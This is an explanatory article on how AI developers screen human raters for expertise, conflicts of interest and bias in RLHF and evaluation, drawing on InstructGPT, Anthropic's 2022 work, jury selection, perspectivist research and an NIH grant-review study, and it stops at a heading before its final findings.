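# Screening human raters for expertise and bias in AI feedback and evaluation

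## What does it mean to screen the people who judge AI systems?

AI developers pay or recruit people, called raters, to judge whether a system's answers are good by comparing, scoring or labeling them. Research papers also call these people annotators or labelers. The rater pool is everyone whose judgments may enter a dataset or an evaluation. Screening raters means deciding who joins that pool and who stays in it. A developer can test applicants before hiring them, check their work later, or drop people whose answers look careless or slanted.

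Raters should know enough to tell a good answer from a bad one, and no outside interest or fixed conviction should determine their judgments. These requirements often conflict, because many people who know a drug, a tax rule or a weapons treaty well have made a living from it or argued about it for years. Excluding everyone with a connection to a subject may therefore leave a developer without most of the people who understand it.

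### From a rater's choice to a model's behaviour

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns from a huge body of text by predicting what comes next. After this training it continues text well but answers questions poorly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a model at this stage completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model produces George W. Bush's name, then continues with other politicians, a gambling law and a stray search query. A model with further training gives only the name and the dates in office.

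Much of that further training uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps. Raters rank several responses to the same prompt by a criterion such as harmlessness. If several raters ranked the same responses, the developer combines their rankings, perhaps by majority. The developer then uses the resulting preference data to train a reward model, a second model that scores any response by predicting how good raters would find it. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce responses that score highly.

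In the third step, if the reward model gives two responses scores that differ by d, the usual formula for the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had raters rank between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. Their training data for the reward model covered about 33,000 prompts.

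A reward model learns from raters' choices without seeing their reasons, so its scores will tend to reward whatever raters respond to, whether that is being correct or sounding learned. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, gives an example in which a user asks how US presidential elections work. One response admits ignorance and suggests a web search. The other explains the Electoral College fluently but gets the numbers wrong, saying that there are 270 electors (there are 538) and that a candidate needs 250 votes to win (it takes 270). Anthropic's reward models gave the fluent response a much higher score. Anthropic had told its raters to reward honesty but didn't expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred responses containing dead links. That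 may be only part of the explanation, since researchers wrote the false answer by hand and the reward models had been trained only on machine-written text.

Developers also use human judgments to evaluate a finished model. In Ouyang and colleagues' main result, raters preferred the answers of a small RLHF-trained model to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times its size. The raters who had supplied the training data also did the main evaluations. If they shared a blind spot, the model would have learned it, and the same people would then have rated the resulting answers highly. The researchers saw at least part of this risk and brought in a second group of raters who had produced no training data. That group preferred the new models at about the same rate, which is somewhat reassuring, but both groups came through the same hiring firms.

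The remaining use is red-teaming, in which a panel looks for harmful or faulty behaviour before or after release. Anthropic's raters did this by trying to coax the model into helping with things like a bank robbery and then picking the more harmful of two responses. Red-teamers have to devise attacks as well as judge responses, and recruiting people to devise attacks raises its own problems.

### Two ways of choosing raters in 2022

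Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The model is old by the standards of the field, but the procedure for selecting its raters is still worth studying closely because the paper reports what OpenAI tested and the cutoffs it used.

OpenAI found its candidates through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Candidates first flagged sensitive text in a set of prompts and responses, some of them likely to provoke strong negative feelings because they were toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political. Researchers had assembled and labelled the set themselves, and they measured how often each candidate's labels matched theirs. Candidates then ranked several model responses to real customer prompts by overall quality, and the researchers measured how closely those rankings agreed with their own.

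Candidates then took a writing test. They answered a small set of sensitive prompts that required some delicacy, and researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged each candidate's grades. Finally, OpenAI asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. It asked this because it wanted a team that could collectively spot offence against many different groups, but the law prevented it from hiring by demographic criteria.

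The cut-offs were 75% agreement on the flagging and ranking tests and 6 out of 7 on the writing. These were soft limits, and the researchers made the final choice by judgment, using anonymised results. The team had about 40 contractors.

This screen mainly selects people whose judgments resemble the researchers'. Candidates lost marks for disagreeing with a researcher, whether they had been careless or the researcher was wrong. That may be acceptable for matters of tone and offence, since OpenAI was entitled to decide what its product should sound like, but it would be a poor way to choose raters for questions about drug interactions. None of the four tests examined knowledge of medicine, law or any other field, and OpenAI generally told its raters to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge.

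The second group of raters, who produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, provide a small piece of evidence about the screen's effect. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened team, so the screen did not produce a more uniform team. That need not count against it, because OpenAI wanted people alert to sensitive content, and such people may well notice more to disagree about. The comparison between the groups was also not designed to test the screen. A more serious problem is that, to save money, most comparisons of model outputs were given to only one contractor. For those items, inter-rater agreement can't be measured, and there is no second rating to offset an odd judgment.

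Bai and colleagues, writing a month later, screened people by the quality of their writing rather than by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. They guessed that people who wrote well and held more interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers better, and they found writing easier to spot-check than labels. They invited experienced US-based workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and waited to see who was most prolific. Roughly twenty people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read those people's conversations and kept on the workers whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. They vetted some Upwork freelancers in a similarly light way and banned a few workers for very poor data.

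Anthropic's researchers hoped that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with heavy checking. They cited the wisdom of the crowd, although twenty people is a small group for that. When they later checked agreement on about 320 comparisons, raters and researchers had picked the same response about 63% of the time, which the paper calls poor. Choosing at random would give 50%. The average Anthropic rater would have missed OpenAI's cutoff, allowing for the difference in tasks.

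Yet Anthropic's largest reward model, which was trained on these raters' judgments, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Much of the raters' disagreement with the researchers was plausibly noise, meaning errors that differ from person to person and average out over many judgments. A shared bias, where raters err in the same direction, would not average out, so the reward model would have learned it.

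In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the raters whose answers were most inconsistent from two existing RLHF datasets. The majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistent raters had been answering at random around the same average as everyone else, removing them should have moved the averages very little, so their ratings evidently leaned in a particular direction. Filtering raters may sound like routine cleanup, but it can change what a model learns to treat as harmful, though this result doesn't show that the remaining raters were right.

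### Expertise, stake and leaning

The word "bias" tends to conflate three properties of a rater that are useful to separate. Expertise is knowledge that lets a rater tell good answers from bad ones in a domain. A stake is a financial, professional or reputational interest in the outcome of the judgment. A leaning is an attitude, held before seeing the case, that pushes the rater's judgment in one direction.

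Suppose a developer wants ratings of a chatbot's medical answers and recruits a nurse, an employee of a drug company and a man who distrusts vaccines. They compare two responses to a parent who asks whether to postpone a baby's vaccination because of a mild cold. Response A says a mild cold is no reason to wait, which is standard medical advice. Response B recommends waiting until the baby has recovered, which sounds responsible. The man who distrusts vaccines picks B. The nurse picks A because she knows the guidance. The company employee also picks A, but her firm makes the vaccine, and she might have picked A even if the guidance had been to wait.

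Another parent asks whether a branded allergy medicine is worth double the price of a generic with the same active ingredient at the same dose. The nurse prefers the response that recommends the generic. If the employee's firm makes the brand, she has a reason to prefer the response that favours it, though she may understand the chemistry better than the nurse. The sceptic has no view about allergy tablets and judges about as well as any other layman.

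So a leaning distorts a rater's labels on some items but not others, and even the best-informed rater can have a stake. Neither is visible in a single answer, since the nurse and the employee gave identical, correct labels on the first question. One rater can also have several of these traits. Some nurses distrust vaccines, and a nurse has a professional stake when the chatbot tells patients they can skip the clinic.

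Expertise, leanings and stakes each call for a different check. Developers can test expertise with gold items, which are questions whose accepted answers they know in advance. A leaning appears as a run of errors in one direction on one topic, provided the test includes that topic. A vaccine sceptic could pass a screen like OpenAI's if none of its items mentioned vaccines. A stake is a fact about someone's circumstances, so the developer usually has to ask about it. Whether a given leaning is a fault depends on the rater's job, and Coyne distinguishes between raters who stand in for the designers, raters who supply evidence and raters who speak with authority for the public.

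### Who the raters are now

In 2022 raters were typically generalists, but by 2026 developers were spending heavily on specialists. The Chinese-language feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 凤凰网, 2026) traces the change to a worry that progress was about to stall. Chatbots trained on general raters' scores had become very good at sounding clever but were still unreliable at work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code and check the result, which it can't do with a financial analysis. AI companies therefore began paying professionals billions of dollars in total to write down in detail what counts as doing a job well.

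These written standards are called rubrics, which list the criteria a person or another AI uses to grade a response. Fortune (2026) describes contractors using them to grade AI systems on tasks such as drafting a legal brief or a financial memo. The contractors worked through Mercor, a San Francisco company that recruits professionals for AI developers and told Fortune it had hired 30,000 people in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor places tens of thousands of experts, including doctors, lawyers and social workers, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. By October 2026 recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), though few raters will earn that much. The Chinese feature follows a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who was drawn in by an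 advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour.

Mercor's applicants are interviewed by an AI that tailors its questions to their field, and staff review the result. The AI asked one applicant, Katya, specific questions about her CV, and her offer required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. This kind of interview tests expertise much more thoroughly than anything OpenAI did in 2022, but it would not by itself reveal conflicts of interest or biases.

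Katya's managers never told her whose AI she was training, referring only to "the client". A rater who does not know who the client is can hardly favour it, but she also cannot disclose a conflict of interest, such as owning the client's shares or working for its rival.

AI systems have taken over part of the raters' work. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed, a model compares two responses using a written principle, and its choice goes into the preference data in place of a human's. According to the September 2026 edition of Lambert's book, the division of labour varies by task. Models now write most of the example answers that developers once bought from people. Academic studies find that AI-generated preferences work about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still treat human preferences as an asset their competitors lack. In evaluation, AI judges do much of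 the scoring, but people still have to create the tests and the correct answers.

This means the remaining humans must be chosen more carefully. One person's quirk has little effect on a reward model trained on thousands of comparisons from many raters. But if one specialist writes a rubric that an AI judge applies to many answers, a slanted criterion affects every judgment unless a reviewer catches it. Katya's project did send each task to other workers for review, though it is unclear how well such reviewers detect a slant as opposed to a mistake.

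Outsiders can check little of this. Coyne finds that developers' technical reports often justify their choices about raters partially, implicitly or not at all. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most methods sections gave no figures for inter-rater agreement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that the datasets open to researchers do not reliably include an identifier for each rater, and usually lack any record of the rater's workload or what the rater had seen beforehand. Without identifiers, nobody can tell whether forty strange labels came from forty people or from one. Lambert adds that the public cannot compare a model's behaviour with the instructions its raters received. OpenAI publishes a long document on how its models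 should behave, but outsiders do not know how it shapes data collection.

### The same problem in a courtroom

Courts have screened jurors for much longer than AI developers have screened raters. In the United States, jury trials begin with voir dire, the questioning of prospective jurors to find those who cannot judge fairly. A lawyer can challenge such a juror for cause by giving a reason, for example that the juror is the defendant's cousin or has said he never believes the police. The juror is removed only if the judge accepts the reason. Each side can also use a limited number of peremptory challenges to remove jurors without giving a reason. Since the early 1970s, some lawyers have guided their peremptory challenges with scientific jury selection, which uses surveys, questionnaires and consultants to predict which jurors will favour their side.

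A developer choosing raters faces much the same problem as a judge choosing jurors. Neither can simply check people's verdicts against the truth, because they need these people to find it. Both have to rely on what candidates reveal about themselves, and candidates may hide a leaning or not know they have one. Whoever does the choosing may also have a stake in the outcome. Lawyers use peremptory challenges to get a sympathetic jury, and a developer that drops raters for disagreeing with its staff may unintentionally end up with a pool that shares the staff's views.

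The comparison with jury selection is weaker for expertise. A court loses little when it dismisses an engineer from the jury in a case about a collapsed bridge, because expert witnesses supply the engineering knowledge and the other side can cross-examine them. An AI developer that dismisses the engineer as a rater has usually lost the only person in the process who could tell whether an answer about the bridge was right.

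## What counts as bias in a rater?

A woman who is eight weeks pregnant asks a chatbot about abortion pills. The chatbot replies that the pills are safe at this stage, that serious complications are rare, and that the decision is hers. A developer asks its raters whether this reply is harmful. One rater, who believes that abortion kills a child, answers yes, while another, who has campaigned for abortion rights, answers no. Each rater's leaning probably settled their answer.

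Whether that makes either of them a bad rater depends on what the developer wants from them. Coyne describes three roles for raters. In extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers don't have time to judge. In evidence, raters tell the designers something they don't know about the facts or about what a community thinks. In authority, raters decide how the system should behave, as representatives of the public, and the designers have a reason to comply even when they disagree. RLHF as a technique doesn't determine which role raters play. As *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out, either experts or the affected public can decide what the input should be.

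### One reply, three roles

Under extension, the abortion opponent's job is to predict what the company's own staff would say. Suppose company policy is that the chatbot should give accurate medical information and leave moral questions to the user. Then the reply is probably fine, and a rater who marks it harmful has made a mistake. The developer should choose people who reproduce its judgments, and it can drop those who diverge too often. Gold items written by staff and agreement between raters are both valid checks, because all the raters are trying to predict the same judgments. Coyne places OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT under extension, since the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Bias in this role means only divergence from the designers' judgments. The campaigner will pass every test if her views happen to match the policy, even if she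 has never read it.

Raters can apparently set aside their own views if they get precise enough instructions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had each group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.20 for raters who reported their personal feelings, 0.15 for those given only a short definition of hate speech, and 0.78 for those given detailed guidelines. Raters with detailed guidelines mostly set aside their own views, but the short definition had no measurable effect. The high score shows that raters followed the guidelines, though it doesn't show whether the guidelines were good.

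The evidence role calls for different people. If the developer wants to know whether serious complications are rare at eight weeks, it needs obstetricians or pharmacists. Ignorance disqualifies a rater here, and so does a conviction that distorts her reading of the medical evidence. An obstetrician who opposes abortion but reports the complication rate accurately is a good rater. Independent experts who agree are more likely to be right, though experts who share a bias will also agree. Coyne treats designers' gold items as a sign of extension. That seems right when the answers are the staff's opinions, but a gold item whose answer comes from clinical trials is a fair test of a factual rater.

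The developer might instead want to know whether the public would find the reply harmful. An obstetrician has no special expertise on that question. The developer needs people who are good at judging public opinion or, more simply, a sample of the public. A sample that excluded opponents of abortion would be a bad one, because their views are part of what the developer is trying to measure. Low agreement among raters no longer suggests poor work either. If 40% of the public would call the reply harmful, raters who split 40 to 60 have reflected public opinion accurately. Coyne therefore wants the reward model to receive the percentage in such cases, whereas a majority verdict is usually enough for matters of fact or for the designers' own preferences.

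An authority panel would look much like that sample, but if it let the reply stand, the developer would have a reason to leave the reply alone, whatever its staff thought. A poll in which 60% find the reply harmless is evidence about the public, and the developer may still decide to change the reply. Coyne compares the panel to a small legislature and adds that the developer probably has to consent to its authority, which companies seldom do explicitly. A conviction about abortion doesn't disqualify a panel member, just as it wouldn't disqualify a voter. Gold items and agreement aren't suitable checks here, because the panel is setting the standard that answers would be checked against. Its discretion doesn't extend to marking the reply harmful because of a spelling mistake, since a member who does that isn't applying any reasonable idea of harm.

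### Pools that work against themselves

Developers can get into trouble by mixing these roles. Coyne regards extension and authority as flatly inconsistent, and a hypothetical case shows why. Suppose 100 people who mirror the public include 40 who find replies like this one harmful. The developer's staff find them harmless, and they screen the pool with a few similar items, dropping anyone who usually disagrees with them. This removes the 40. The remaining 60 approve the reply unanimously, inter-rater agreement looks excellent, and the developer announces that a panel of ordinary people has cleared its chatbot. The panel's approval is no evidence that the public finds the reply harmless, because the developer had already removed everyone who would have objected.

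Coyne uses the term "misattribution" for this kind of gap between how a developer describes its raters and how it uses them. Misattribution is worse than an ordinary design mistake because the developer appears to give the public some responsibility while keeping control of the result, and can then blame the panel if the chatbot does harm.

Coyne identifies two other failures, both easier to commit by accident. One is self-defeat, where parts of the process work against each other. Anthropic's researchers in 2022 let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, which suggests they wanted independent evidence, but they also kept a Slack channel for discussing hard cases, which made the raters less independent. Coyne grants that the channel may have been necessary in practice. The other failure is fragmentation, which comes from vague instructions. If raters are asked only whether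 the abortion reply is harmful, one may apply company policy, another her conscience and a third her guess about public opinion, so the average of their answers measures none of these things.

Some combinations work. If the designers just want the chatbot to be medically accurate, then choosing raters for medical knowledge serves both extension and evidence. Evidence and authority can also be combined. Coyne cites the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that people have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries track the truth and because their members are randomly selected. A panel member might still find it awkward to seek the truth while speaking for her constituents.

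### Who can stand in for the public?

Whether raters need to be representative depends on their role. Representativeness is unnecessary under extension, since a company that wants its own house style doesn't need a national sample. It is essential for reports of public opinion and for authority. Factual questions about harm instead need diversity, meaning a wide range of experience. For example, a woman who has taken abortion pills may notice that a reply never mentions when to go to hospital. The pool needs someone with her experience, but the proportion of such women in it doesn't matter and could be 2% or 20%.

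Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried to build a representative pool with sortition, the lottery with demographic quotas used to select citizens' assemblies. They started from PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies and their demographics. The lottery drew 145 raters who matched US adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, to within a tenth of each target share. They then tested models against 75 principles from a separate, representative US panel. Models trained only on the 145 raters' preferences followed these principles better than models trained on the whole dataset.

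That is decent evidence that the make-up of a rater pool affects the finished model. The claim that the panel speaks for Americans is weaker, because the lottery ignored where PRISM's raters had taken part, and the panel came from several locales. A Canadian of the right age, religion and marital status could fill an American quota. Her opinions might be typical of Americans, which would be good enough for a poll, but she has no standing to decide anything on their behalf.

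Demographic quotas may also miss the differences that matter. For *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated 150 prompts for harm and reported their demographics, values and moral attitudes. These traits alone explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when the analysis let them interact, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Li and colleagues point out that most of the variation lay between prompts, which left little for traits to explain. Still, *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern for hate speech, where gender and education predicted little but people's social media habits and concern about toxic content predicted a good deal. A developer that wants the public's view of the abortion reply would probably do better to match its pool to opinion polls on abortion than to census data on marital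 status.

### When is disagreement an error?

Fleisig and colleagues belong to a movement called perspectivism, which treats disagreement between raters as information. They argue that developers confuse two meanings of "bias". In the statistical sense, a rater is biased if her labels are far from the truth, which developers often take to be the group's average. In the everyday sense, she is biased if she is prejudiced. A rater who knows the community a post came from may differ from the average because the other raters misread the post, and any prejudice is then in the average rather than in her labels. Fleisig and colleagues would count her lived experience of that community as expertise.

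Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, go further, arguing that developers should preserve variation between raters as an end in itself. They would recruit raters the way a survey organisation recruits respondents and publish each person's labels. But a chatbot usually has to give the woman one reply. Xu and colleagues suggest recording the dissent alongside the decision, as courts do when judges disagree.

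Perspectivists have good evidence that much disagreement is legitimate. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that raters disagreed about the better response in 39% of comparisons in one preference dataset and 24% in another. They read samples of these disagreements and judged that factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt had influenced over three-quarters of them. A rater who prefers short answers isn't mistaken. The researchers agreed with each other only moderately about the causes, so the proportion is rough.

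Plain error is also common. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four people labeled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, the same people judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. Counting each label once per item, they had given 878 labels, and 129 of these no longer had the support of anyone who had chosen them. Removing the labels that raters had given and then rejected raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale similar to kappa, and left an average of 1.5 different labels per item. So both sides are right about part of the disagreement. These rates shouldn't be applied to other tasks, because the researchers deliberately picked sentences that had divided earlier raters, and some people may have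 been persuaded by a colleague's explanation.

Safety ratings also mix errors with reasonable disagreement. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, studied 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated, and worked out simple rules that reproduced each person's labels. Some raters seemed to mark a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, which is an error whatever their values, because their task was to judge the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of challenging the user, and the instructions didn't say whether changing the subject was acceptable. Oesterling and colleagues class this as an ambiguity in the policy, but concede that resolving an ambiguity often means choosing between values. A majority vote would discard both the misreadings and the reasonable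 objections.

Some answers express no view. Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM rater who had scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They recommend repeating items to check whether raters are consistent. This is especially useful for public panels, where neither gold items nor agreement between raters is a suitable test. But a rater who misreads the question the same way every time will pass, as will one with fixed, extreme views. In their harm data, the more consistent raters were also more severe, so dropping the others would skew a sample of the public towards severity. The check also penalizes panel members for changing their minds, which those with real authority are surely allowed to do. Fleisig and colleagues mention a gentler check, which is to include a few items so clear that nobody could reasonably disagree about them.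 These catch people who aren't reading, without judging raters on their answers to contested items.

### Splitting the judgment

Coyne proposes that the developer divide the task into dimensions, each with its own raters, instructions and checks, rather than ask one pool for a single verdict. For the abortion reply, clinicians would judge whether complications are rare, and a representative sample would judge whether the wording is offensive. An authority panel would decide whether a chatbot should take any position on abortion. The company's own raters would handle tone, where Coyne thinks a developer's rights over its product matter most. The abortion opponent could then sit on the authority panel without her convictions affecting the medical labels.

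The word "safe" is harder to assign. Clinicians can say how often serious complications occur, but calling the pills safe also requires a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. The opponent will add that the pills are not safe for the fetus, and medical evidence can't settle whether that should count. The developer could divide the question again, asking clinicians for the complication rate and the panel whether a treatment with that rate should be called safe.

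However, splitting a judgment into factual questions may change the result. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented a dress code, a school meal policy, rules for dogs in apartment buildings and a policy for online comments. Some participants only reported facts, such as whether a dog was large, and the researchers then applied the rule. Others saw the rule and judged whether each item broke it. Each setting had 2,000 images or texts, with 20 people per item in each condition. The factual reports produced more violations, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. People who knew the rule were also less likely to report the facts that would count as a violation, for 11 of the 12 features. Telling the people who only reported facts about the setting didn't remove the difference.

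People seem to decide whether a dog is large based partly on what will happen to the dog. Clinicians might describe the same risk differently if they knew their answer could get a reply blocked. But trained professionals estimating a rate may be less swayed by consequences than online workers judging pictures of dogs. A developer that splits its questions could test for this cheaply by also asking a few raters the whole question and comparing the results.

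Someone also has to decide which question goes to which pool. Coyne would ask an authority panel whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Who won is a matter of fact, but Coyne thinks a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Another designer could reasonably treat it as a question of accuracy and send it to people who know the election results. Someone must also decide whose verdict weighs more when the clinicians approve a reply and the panel rejects it. Coyne accepts this and says designers can put that decision to any of the three kinds of rater as well. If the designers make it themselves, they also decide how much authority the public panel has.

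## When is an expert with a stake better than a neutral non-expert?

Suppose a developer wants accuracy scores for a chatbot's answers about a blood-pressure drug. Pharmacologists who have worked for the manufacturer understand the drug, but they may be too generous to answers that praise it. People with no ties to the company and no pharmacology training have no reason to favour the drug, but they will often have to guess. Simple algebra shows when each group gives better scores, and studies of research grants and drug approvals give some idea of how large the effects are in practice.

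### Bias, noise and the size of the pool

Suppose an answer deserves the score T, and each rater in a pool gives it T + b + e. Here b is the pool's shared bias, and e is the rater's own noise, which averages zero and has standard deviation s. If n raters work independently, their mean score misses T by b plus the average of their n noise terms. Squaring this miss gives b², the square of the average noise, and a cross term that averages out to zero. The average of n independent noise terms has variance s²/n, so

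expected squared error = b² + s²/n

Adding raters shrinks the second term and does nothing to the first.

Suppose the pharmacologists have a bias of b = 0.5 and a standard deviation of s = 1, and the laypeople have b = 0 and s = 2. A single pharmacologist then has an expected squared error of 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, against 4 for a single layperson. Pools of n raters have equal error when 0.25 + 1/n = 4/n, which gives n = 12. In larger pools, the laypeople do better. A hundred laypeople have an error of 0.04, while the pharmacologists' error stays above 0.25 however many there are.

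Cost can further favor laypeople. If a pharmacologist's rating costs four times as much as a layperson's, a budget that buys m lay ratings buys only m/4 expert ones. The experts' error is then 0.25 + 4/m and the laypeople's is 4/m, so the laypeople have the lower error at every budget.

This assumes that the laypeople have no shared error, which is seldom realistic. People with no stake in a drug can still share a misconception about it. For example, many laypeople would agree that a baby with a mild cold should wait to be vaccinated, and asking more of them wouldn't help. If the laypeople's shared error is c, they match the expert at n = 3/(0.25 − c²), which is about 19 raters when c is 0.3 and about 33 when c is 0.4. Once c reaches 0.5, no number of laypeople can match the expert.

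| Raters per answer | Experts (b = 0.5, s = 1) | Non-experts (s = 2), no shared error | Non-experts, shared error 0.4 | Non-experts, shared error 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 4.00 | 4.16 | 4.36 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Non-experts can share an error on every answer even if their errors average zero across the dataset. For example, laypeople who can't tell good answers about the drug from bad ones might give every answer a middling score, plus some noise. They would overrate bad answers and underrate good ones by the same amount overall, but on any single answer their shared error would be in one direction. If the answers' true scores have a standard deviation of 1, the crowd's expected squared error can't fall below 1, however large the crowd. Two of the biased pharmacologists would get it down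 to 0.75.

The value of n isn't always obvious. For most InstructGPT comparisons, OpenAI had just one contractor rate each comparison, which seems to favour the knowledgeable rater. But a reward model trains on many similar comparisons, so noise averages out across them while a recurring preference for the manufacturer's drug remains. Bias therefore probably matters more in a large training set than the one-rater figures suggest, while noise matters more in a small evaluation made up of hard questions.

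The effect of a rater's bias also depends on the task format. If she habitually scores everything half a point too low, her separate scores will be wrong by that amount, but the error cancels when she picks the better of two responses. A bias that favours one response over the other still distorts comparisons, as when only one of them recommends a drug she has a stake in.

### Grant committees at the National Institutes of Health

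Danielle Li's *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017) is the most direct attempt to measure this trade-off. It studies how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards its main grant, the R01. Committees of working scientists score the applications. Up to three members read each application first, and their scores largely determine whether the committee discusses it. After the discussion, all members score it anonymously, and NIH funds applications almost strictly in order of average score until the money runs out.

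In her 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, Li linked 93,558 NIH applications, submitted by 36,785 scientists between 1992 and 2005, to the attendance lists of more than 2,000 committee meetings. She counted an applicant as related to a reviewer if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. NIH barred an applicant's co-authors, advisers, students and colleagues from taking part in the review, so this measure reflects intellectual closeness rather than friendship or employment.

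Good scientists get cited more by everyone, including reviewers, so if related applicants did well, they might simply have been better. To address this, Li used the distinction between permanent and temporary committee members. Permanent members serve four-year terms, while temporary members come in as needed. Permanent members have more influence because they typically give first readings to eight to ten applications each, compared with one or two for temporary members, and must attend every discussion. But the two groups are much alike as scientists, and many people serve in both roles at different times.

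Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers, but by different numbers of permanent reviewers. Suppose two applicants have each been cited by one reviewer, the first by a permanent one and the second by a temporary one. The first applicant has a more influential specialist in the room, but there is little reason to think her science is better. Li checked this and found that the two groups' applications were of almost identical quality.

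Li also needed to know how good the rejected applications were. Most funders never find out, because they see results only from work they paid for. But R01 applicants need unusually strong preliminary results, so they have often nearly finished the research they propose, and they tend to publish it whether or not they win the grant. Li searched for articles that the same applicant published within a year of the review and whose title or abstract shared several meaningful words with the application's title. For instance, an application on "Traumatic Brain Injury and Marrow Stromal Cells" would match an article about treating brain injury in rats with those cells. She measured the application's quality by the citations those articles had received by 2008.

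Grant-funded research usually takes more than a year to complete and publish, so funding should have had little effect on this measure. Li could test this because NIH's institutes have different budgets, so one may fund an application whose score would fall just short at another. Among applications with similar scores, the funded ones did not have higher measured quality than the unfunded ones.

### How Li separated favouritism from knowledge

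If related applicants win more often, the reviewers may be favouring their own field or may know more about it. To separate these explanations, Li adapted a theory of strategic advice that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. In their model, someone who knows the facts advises someone who has to make a decision. Giving the advice takes no money or effort, nobody can verify it, and the two people want somewhat different things. Crawford and Sobel showed that such advice can still be informative, but becomes less so as the two people's interests diverge.

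In Li's version, a committee wants to fund an application only if its expected quality is above U, the value of the best alternative use of the money. A reviewer estimates the quality, more precisely if the application is in her own area, and recommends funding or rejection. She wants what the committee wants on unrelated applications, but she gets an extra benefit, B, if a related one is funded, so she recommends related applications whenever her estimate is above U − B. The committee knows this but can't tell whether the estimate behind a particular recommendation is also above U.

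Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, U is 70, and the reviewer can judge quality perfectly. Without her, the committee would fund nothing, because the average application is worth only 50. If B is 10, she recommends everything above 60. Those applications average 80, so the committee does better by following her, even though it will fund some between 60 and 70 that it shouldn't. If B is 40, she recommends everything above 30. Those applications average only 65, so the committee is better off ignoring her. The committee gains from following her whenever B is below 30, despite knowing she is biased.

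Li's statistical test follows from this model. Imagine plotting each application's chance of funding against its quality, with one line for related applicants and another for unrelated ones. Favouritism lifts the whole line for related applicants, good and bad alike. Expertise makes the line steeper, because a reviewer who sees quality more clearly helps the good applications and hurts the bad ones. In its simplest form the equation is

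chance of funding = α₀ + α₁Q + α₂P + α₃PQ

where Q is quality and P is closeness to the reviewers. A positive α₂ indicates favouritism and a positive α₃ indicates expertise. Li also controlled for the applicant's past publications, past grants, sex and other characteristics.

A higher success rate for related applicants would not prove favouritism. Committees put more weight on praise from someone who knows the field, so strong applications from that field could win more often even if every reviewer were impartial.

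### What she found

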